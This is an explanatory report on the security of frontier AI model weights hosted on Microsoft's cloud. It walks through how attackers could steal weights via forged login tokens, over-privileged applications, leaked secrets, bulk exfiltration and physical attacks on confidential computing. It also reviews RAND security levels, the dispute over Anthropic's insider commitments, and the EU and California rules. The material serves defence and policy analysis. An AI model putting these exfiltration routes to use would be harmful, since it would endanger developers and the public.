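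All of Microsoft's repairs to its signing keys are based on the assumption that an attacker must steal the private key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could instead calculate the private key from the published public key, and a hardware security module would not prevent this.

Microsoft plans to replace today's cryptographic methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that a quantum computer should not be able to solve. In July 2026 it said it had brought its timetable forward and aimed to make the change in its critical products and services by 2029. It already offers two of the new methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. In November 2025 its work on identity systems and certificates was still limited to early planning and a few trials.

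Microsoft gives "harvest now, decrypt later" as a reason to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography quickly. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have a capable quantum computer. This is a good reason to change how Microsoft encrypts data, but it doesn't apply to login tokens. To forge a token, an attacker has to work out the private signing key while services still trust it. Automatic key rotation therefore helps, unless the quantum computer can work out the key before that trust ends.

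## Could the same methods reach AI models on Microsoft's cloud?

None of these intrusions is known to have led to the theft of an AI model. But the same methods could work against a model on Microsoft's cloud if only logins protect it, because a forged token or an over-privileged application gets past them. Developers can add a physical limit on how much data can leave, and chips that decrypt a model only after proving what software they are running. Both protections depend much less on logins. Microsoft and the developers have published little about whether they use either.

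A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Copying the weights also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with it. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak began with a break-in at a cloud company.

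### Which models Microsoft hosts

OpenAI has the longest-standing arrangement with Microsoft. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through Microsoft Foundry, the service Azure customers use to access AI models (Microsoft, 2026). It supports them in 28 Azure regions. Customers can choose to have their data processed only in the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific, so at least one copy of each model must be running in each of those areas.

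Microsoft also has legal rights to OpenAI's weights and the code for running them, which it kept under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could now sell its products on any cloud.

Anthropic's Claude models came to Foundry later. Microsoft (2025) announced them on 18 November 2025, but at first they did not run on Azure. In April 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's support site that Claude still ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic (Sondre, 2026). A version that runs on Azure followed in June, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). It uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems, and customers can still choose the version that Anthropic hosts.

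According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic operates the Azure version itself. While Claude runs there, its weights must therefore be in the memory of machines in Microsoft's data centres. This does not establish who holds the decryption keys or whether a Microsoft administrator could copy the weights.

Microsoft also trains its own models. One of them, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that the company had privately compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models, including the one underlying GPT-5.6. This suggests that Microsoft can examine OpenAI's models more closely than ordinary customers can.

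None of the three companies appears to have published where it stores its weights, how many copies exist or who can decrypt them. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of locations would help a thief. But the number of copies matters because, as RAND warned, backups and files left over from training may be less well protected than the main copy.

### One file, three ways in

Suppose a developer keeps a model with one trillion parameters on Azure. The weights are in an encrypted file in cloud storage, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. The program that runs the model has its own identity in the developer's tenant. Each time it starts, it logs in to Entra ID and receives one token for the storage service and another for the key service. It uses the tokens to fetch the file and the key, then loads the decrypted weights into the chips' memory.

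This example is invented, and real systems probably have more protections, but it shows where each of the hackers' methods should fail.

| Method | What the hackers would try | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Forged token | Pose as the program that runs the model | Signing keys that nobody can copy, complete checks on tokens, and storage that accepts requests only from the developer's own machines |
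| Over-privileged application | Use an old application to give themselves access to the file and the key | Removing the application's powers, and requiring a second person to approve new access |
| Leaked secret | Log in to the storage service with a password or key found in an email | Short-lived secrets, and a decryption key that the same secret cannot reach |

The hackers would forge a token, as Storm-0558 did to get into Exchange Online, but name the storage service as its intended recipient. Nobody has shown that the key stolen before 2023 would have worked for storage. The flaw that Mollema found in 2025 is a closer precedent, because it could have given an outsider an administrator's access to Azure. An administrator can often change the network rules too, so restricting storage to the developer's own machines might not have kept the intruder out for long.

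An over-privileged application would be just as dangerous if it could grant permissions, as the one in Microsoft's test tenant apparently could. RAND recommended that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. These rules work only if the system also enforces them on applications, because hackers who control an application that can grant itself access don't need anyone's approval.

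According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through a leaked Azure access token that gave more access than its creator intended. The data included more than 30,000 internal Teams messages and backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys. It is not known to have included model weights, but 38 terabytes is the size of 38 copies of the model in this example.

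Encryption is most useful against a leaked secret. If the secret opens only the storage service, the thief gets a file they can't read without the key.

### When the key service trusts the same login

Encryption may give almost no protection against the other two methods. In this example, the key service checks a token from Entra ID before it allows use of the key. Hackers who can forge a token for the storage service can forge another for the key service. Their request would appear to come from the program that is supposed to have the key, so the key service would grant it.

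Keeping the key in a hardware security module would not change this, because the key service would still use it for anyone with an acceptable token. In many cloud systems, the hackers would not need to make the second request, because the storage service automatically decrypts files for anyone it admits.

RAND defines an independent security layer as a defence that should hold even if every other defence has failed completely. By this definition, the storage service's access control and the file's encryption are one layer, because both fail if an attacker can get Entra ID to accept a false identity. RAND recommended two independent layers against criminal groups and insiders, four against most state operations and eight against the most determined ones.

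The developer could add a second layer of protection by keeping the decryption key outside Microsoft's cloud, in a system with its own logins. An intruder with a forged Entra ID token could then reach the stored file but not decrypt it. But the weights would still have to be readable in the memory of Microsoft's machines while the model ran, so an intruder who controlled those machines might copy them.

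### Weights are much bigger than email

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits a second, a typical speed for a good home connection, takes about 22 hours.

The emails that Storm-0558 stole from the State Department would have taken minutes to transfer. Nobody has published their total size, so the table uses an assumed average of 100 kilobytes per email, including attachments.

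| What a thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | About 2 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 60,000 emails | 6 gigabytes | 8 minutes |
| A model with one trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |
| MAI-Base-2, at one byte per parameter | 2.8 terabytes | 62 hours |

If the emails averaged a full megabyte, they would have taken 80 minutes, and the one-trillion-parameter model would still be about 17 times larger.

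Size alone does not protect a model. Data centres have much faster connections than homes do, and at 10 gigabits a second the same one-terabyte model could be copied in 13 minutes. A thief could also copy it slowly to avoid attention. Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard both had access to mailboxes for about six weeks or more. Copying the model over six weeks would take only 2.2 megabits a second, which is less than many video streams use.

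But a limit on outgoing data can hinder a thief much more than a customer, because a model's answers are short pieces of text while its weights are enormous. RAND therefore suggested that, to resist most state hackers, developers should physically restrict the connections of any system that holds weights, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. It gave 5% of the weights' size per year as a possible limit, at which stealing the whole model would take 20 years. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would be 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

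This limit's great advantage is that it applies to everyone, since a forged token or a stolen administrator's account cannot make a cable carry more data. A limit set in software would be weaker, because an intruder with administrator access might raise it.

Thieves could reduce the amount of data they have to take, though. Models often still work well when each parameter is rounded to half a byte, which would cut the 20 years to ten. Stealing only part of a model might also be useful. RAND advised developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, which would cut the time to two years or less.

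The limit could also hinder legitimate use. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 300 English words, a second, which would serve only a small number of customers at once. A developer could divide a popular service among many machines, each with its own limit, but hackers who got into 100 of them could take a different hundredth of the model from each. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and caused little disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

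RAND's suggestions for researchers show how hard it is to choose a limit on outgoing data. For machines on which researchers run their own code, RAND suggested a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggested that each researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month, enough to copy the example model at half a byte per parameter in ten months.

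These limits would protect little besides weights. A signing key is too small for any practical limit to stop its theft, and an email system has to let messages out. RAND pointed out that a model's design is also small enough for an engineer to remember.

### Chips that prove what they are running

Confidential computing could protect the weights while the model runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory, as on the machines that sign Microsoft's tokens, so the operator should not be able to read it. The specialised chips that do most of an AI model's calculation need similar protection.

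The developer can then release the decryption key only to a machine that has proved what it is running:

1. The machine starts, and its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is unique to it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on a list of approved software.
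4. If both are correct, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected program can read.

A forged Entra ID token would not be enough to get the key, because the hackers could not produce the chip's signature. They could still start the approved software on a genuine machine, but the software would only answer questions, as it does for customers.

This protection has two obvious weak points: the list of approved software and the software itself. If an Entra ID administrator can edit the list, hackers who take over that administrator's account can add a program that copies the weights, so the scheme again depends on the login it was meant to replace. As for the software, RAND recommended letting it output only the model's answers, never the weights or their key. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that hackers might combine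 several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would reveal.

In 2024, the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for everyday use with AI chips. The technology has advanced since then. At a 2026 industry conference, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described a system called Confidential Tenancy, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026). It would give customers cryptographic control over what data can leave, so that even a hacked cloud provider could not take it. This would address much of the worry about Microsoft's own administrators, but the system is still a plan, and the consortium exists to promote confidential computing.

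Nvidia's Blackwell chips also have a gap, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They rely on the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, when ideally the AI chip would do both itself. A flaw in the main processor could therefore expose the model's weights. Claude runs on a version of Blackwell in Azure, but Anthropic did not mention confidential computing when it announced the service, so it is unclear whether this gap matters there.

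### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers published two physical attacks on confidential computing, WireTap and TEE.fail. In both, they attached equipment to the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. From the recordings they worked out the secret key that the processor uses to sign attestations. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine appear protected.

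As with the forged tokens of 2023, the key service would be trusting a signature that somebody else can make.

A thief might be able to exploit this without entering one of Microsoft's data centres. If the developer's key service accepted any genuine chip of the right type, the thief could buy a server, extract its chip's key in a private laboratory and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still have to reach the key service and obtain the encrypted weights. Developers can make this harder by accepting only specific chips they know are in guarded buildings.

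*Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) listed both attacks among several others, such as BadRAM and Fabricked. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail had an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, probably because chipmakers do not promise that their chips will resist someone who can open the machine. That is reasonable for most customers, but AI developers may face governments that can recruit or threaten a data-centre technician. Physical security would not stop every attack, because the flaw with the highest severity score on Sardar's list, 7.5 out of 10, was in how machines exchange attestations over a network.

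Confidential computing is still useful despite these attacks. The hackers who broke into Microsoft between 2020 and 2024 are not known to have touched any of its hardware. If confidential computing forced them to, an attack would be slower and riskier, and they could no longer carry out all of it from abroad.

### How much security would be enough?

RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, according to which attackers each should stop. The levels are a rough guide based largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones.

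| Level | Whom it should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second factor for accounts with sensitive access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nobody can read the weights directly, except on an isolated network |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physical limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
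| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, or in special tamper-proof devices |

Defending against the groups that broke into Microsoft requires SL4 or above. RAND suspected that cloud companies' standard services could not meet SL4's requirements for storing weights, although a specially built one might. This applies to Amazon and Google as much as to Microsoft. At SL3, RAND also barred any third-party service from accessing the weights but allowed developers to store them in the cloud, so it presumably meant that the host should keep the file without being able to read it.

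Developers have not published their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker's personal guess was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this is roughly right, most of them were not yet ready to defend against the hackers described here, whichever cloud they used.

SL5 security did not exist anywhere in 2024, according to RAND. Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for it in March 2026, aiming to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would keep weights in sealed enclosures inside a network with no outside connections, and move large files between buildings only on encrypted physical media. Hackers could not simply log in to such a network with a forged token from Microsoft's cloud. Customers could not reach it either, so the design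 suits models that a developer uses for its own research, not those it sells through Foundry. For models on sale, RAND had suggested tamper-proof devices that can run a model but never release its weights, but knew of none in existence.

Thiergart and colleagues thanked contributors by name, including OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. They named nobody from Microsoft, though the list was unfinished.

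Basic defences also matter against states. Midnight Blizzard is among the most capable hacking groups in the world, and it got into Microsoft in 2023 by guessing the password of a test account that had no second factor. Requiring a second factor is one of the measures in SL1. RAND cited Google Cloud's finding that state hackers regularly exploit weak passwords, which accounted for nearly half of all security incidents on its customers' accounts.

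A developer's security level therefore depends on the easiest route to any copy of the weights. Even if the connection to its main copy were so slow that copying the weights out would take 20 years, an attacker could steal them in an afternoon if a researcher had left another copy in an old test tenant.

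## Do AI developers' security commitments cover their cloud hosts?

On 18 November 2025, the day Microsoft announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude models, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that a model's weights cannot be safer than the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic had promised more security than its hosts could provide. Two Anthropic employees disagreed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which no longer lists the attackers it covers and has no specific rule for cloud hosts.

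### Habryka's argument

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, was in force at the time. It required a level of protection called the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that might, for example, help people with only basic scientific training make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released under this standard.

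The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four steps:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams".
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka inferred this from the many regions in which these companies offered Claude.
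3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs or secretly sending a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

It would follow that Anthropic was not protected against a group it had promised to stop. Habryka complained that Anthropic's actions did not match its policy, though he did not think the company was being especially reckless.

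Claude did not run on Azure until June 2026, so he was wrong at the time to assume that offering it through Microsoft's Foundry service meant sending the weights to Microsoft. The argument could still apply to Amazon and Google.

Habryka's claim about physical access is stronger. A month earlier, researchers had shown that someone who attached equipment to a server could defeat confidential computing. Habryka also cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to resist such attacks. He took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet those requirements.

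A commenter objected that physical access to a machine is not the same as access to its data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its employees can reach customers' data, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a technician could not simply log in, but weaker evidence that a team could not get in by tampering with the hardware, and it does not cover Microsoft's servers.

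The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an executive could arrange the theft in secret. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in its hosts' data centres, or access logs that the hosts could not alter. But he had no direct evidence, and Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with particular hosts.

### Who counts as an insider?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change had addressed this concern.

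That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes it in the policy's version history as a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Clinton's two answers are compatible if the hosts met the standard but it did not cover theft by the hosts' own executives.

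Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said that the attack Habryka described was out of scope. But he later explained that he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He thought the policy did cover a host's employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he added that vetting the hosts was not his responsibility.

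The dispute therefore involves at least three meanings of one term.

| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Does the policy cover theft by a host's technician? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff, as Habryka read it | Yes, the technician is an outside attacker |
| Anyone who can reach systems that process weights | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, as Karnofsky read it | Yes, unless the technician has that authorisation |

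Habryka estimated that the exclusion would cover 50 to 100 people as he read it, and 2,000 or 3,000 if it included everyone at the hosts who could reach the machines. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access.

Habryka's reading of the policy seems better. The policy's list of attackers referred to "internal employees". Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change also said that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The policy also required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard when a model ran in a partner's environment, which would mean little if the requirement didn't cover the partner's staff. Karnofsky could cite CISA's broader definition of "insider", but a general definition matters less than the policy's own wording.

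This does not show that Anthropic broke its promise. Even if the standard covered hosts' staff, Anthropic met it as long as those staff could not extract the weights, and no outsider has published a test of whether they could.

### Would a host steal from its customer?

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. That year has passed without any public sign of an attempt, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a successful theft might stay secret.

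Habryka also sketched a case in which theft might be profitable. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected loss is a tenth of what getting caught would cost. In purely financial terms, Microsoft would therefore come out ahead if getting caught cost it less than 30% of its value.

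Max Hodak replied to Habryka on Twitter that executives don't make such calculations about crimes that could send them to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. Both have a point, but a host's executives are probably not the main danger. They would be risking their freedom and their company's future, whereas a spy who hacks into the same data centre from abroad risks very little.

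The 2025 policy covered state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods, but not those who "specifically target us", for example with novel attacks. Midnight Blizzard's password spray in 2023 used a very common method, while Storm-0558's forged tokens were closer to a novel attack. Both groups were targeting Microsoft. It is unclear whether the policy would have covered such a group if it broke into a host for other reasons, came across Claude's weights and stole them.

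Excluding insiders also made it harder to know what the policy promised about outsiders. One commenter pointed out that criminals typically hack an insider and use that person's access. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network this way in 2021, through an engineer's laptop. A developer that does not protect its weights against insiders may also fail to protect them against hackers who have taken over insiders' accounts.

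### Are Microsoft's data centres weaker?

In a postscript, Habryka suggested that hosting Claude at Microsoft would make matters much worse. He understood Microsoft's data-centre security to be "substantially worse" than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that attackers with fewer resources than a state could now get Claude's weights, but stressed that he was "really not confident" of this. He published the argument because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had expressed concern.

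As far as anyone has reported, the hackers worked entirely remotely, so the known intrusions do not show that Microsoft's data centres are physically weaker than its rivals'. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft protected login keys less well than its rivals did, but it did not compare the companies' locks, guards or hardware.

The intrusions support the worry that hackers could reach model weights through a host's login system, however good the host's physical security is. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic's protections on Azure rely on Microsoft's login system, which neither company has disclosed.

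Microsoft also used poorly supervised engineers in China to work on the Defense Department's cloud systems. If Microsoft accepted this for the Pentagon, a customer might reasonably ask who maintains the machines that run its models. But this is evidence of loose supervision, not of theft, and no comparable public record exists for Amazon or Google.

Habryka's guess that weaker attackers could succeed has less support. State hackers carried out the most serious known intrusions into Microsoft's own systems. Midnight Blizzard's password spray needed little skill, but the group's next steps needed more. The criminals who stole GitHub's internal repositories in 2026 took source code, and nothing suggests they came close to accessing any model's weights.

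### What the developers promise now

Anthropic replaced the disputed policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the old policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

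The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it does not repeat the list of attackers. It covers hosts only indirectly, by making one official responsible for checking that major contracts, including those with deployment partners, are consistent with the policy.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Under them, once AI can automate the work of large teams of leading researchers, developers should show that stolen model weights would not help even users backed by the most powerful states cause a catastrophe. The recommendations also include controls on insiders, including the developer's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

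According to one of them, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This bears directly on Habryka's complaint, because if such a regime existed and included Google and Microsoft, Anthropic would no longer need to plan for espionage by two of its own hosts.

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major hosts, choose another word than "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification, but also said the policy was probably too detailed. By dropping the list, Anthropic removed the contradiction but did not clarify whether its commitments cover its cloud hosts. Outsiders now have less to hold it to, and the change came four months before Claude began to run on Azure.

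In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computers themselves. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and expands its "bare-metal" deployments, in which a developer runs its software directly on a machine without the host's usual software layer in between. Bare-metal deployment would reduce Anthropic's dependence on the host's software, but the host's technicians could still open the case of a rented machine.

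Anthropic has also built prototypes of isolated environments for its own work. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though its experiments had mostly measured lost productivity and had not included matching physical security. It aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

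Other developers' policies leave similar gaps. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists the security of model weights as one of the elements they share. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework that April.

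| Policy | Attackers it covers | State hackers | Cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A list, from activists to corporate espionage teams | Only those using untargeted methods | Models there had to meet the same standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No list | Named only in recommendations for the industry | No specific rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Describes controls instead of listing attackers | No separate promise | No separate promise |
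| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for models it rates high-risk | Not promised at that level | Microsoft is itself the host |

Microsoft's wording is the most interesting for its customers, because Habryka was worried about Microsoft's insiders. But the framework concerns Microsoft's own models, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft will protect OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Microsoft wrote that security practices for models that pose a critical risk needed further work and would probably include physical limits on outgoing data.

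### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, even if they rent that infrastructure from another company. This duty falls on the model's provider, so Microsoft has it for its own models but does not take it on just by hosting Claude.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed. Under the code, each developer must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, outside attackers who do not work for states, and any others it expects. A developer that uses Microsoft's cloud would find it hard to argue that it does not expect state hackers.

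METR (2025) wrote a model safety framework that draws mainly on the code. It calls for developers to encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored access within the company and protect against insiders. It exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little.

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording avoids the dispute over insiders, since it covers a host's technician either way. But the law does not specify how strong the protection must be. It requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it, which makes a modest commitment easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

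Anthropic's SB 53 framework, published in December 2025, covers the protection of model weights. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, so breaking it would not in itself violate SB 53.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do | Choose a security goal and take measures to meet it | Publish its approach and follow it |
| Does it set a fixed level of security? | No, though it lists measures | No |
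| Does it cover state hackers? | If the developer expects them | It covers all "external parties" but sets no standard |
| Does it bind the host directly? | No | No |

The two also differ on when a developer has to report a theft. Under the code, developers should report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident.

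Developers can also bind their hosts by contract. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says companies hosting its data or infrastructure must have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Such requirements are probably the most direct protection against a careless host, but they are fairly undemanding. Microsoft held many such certifications throughout the 2020–2024 intrusions.

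In an early proposal, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic suggested that governments make certain security practices a condition of public contracts for both AI companies and cloud providers. It argued that this would affect the whole market almost like a regulation, because a few American cloud companies serve most leading developers. The idea depends on governments demanding the right practices, which the Cyber Safety Review Board found the US government had not consistently done.

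### Who checks?

Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including how it protects their weights. Its policy requires outside review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern Anthropic, gained the power to request a review. After the August report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not yet used this power.

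Even a full review might not settle Habryka's question. Under the policy, reviewers should be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, who may not know how to inspect a data centre. Anthropic can divide a report among several specialists, so it could add one who does. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. It could show whether an official had checked the contract with Microsoft, but not whether a Microsoft employee could copy the weights.

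Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to internal information than outside testers usually get. The evaluators could ask how the weights are protected on Azure, but checking the answer would also require Microsoft's cooperation. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for regular outside audits of its security, and the auditors would likewise need Microsoft's cooperation to check protections on Azure.
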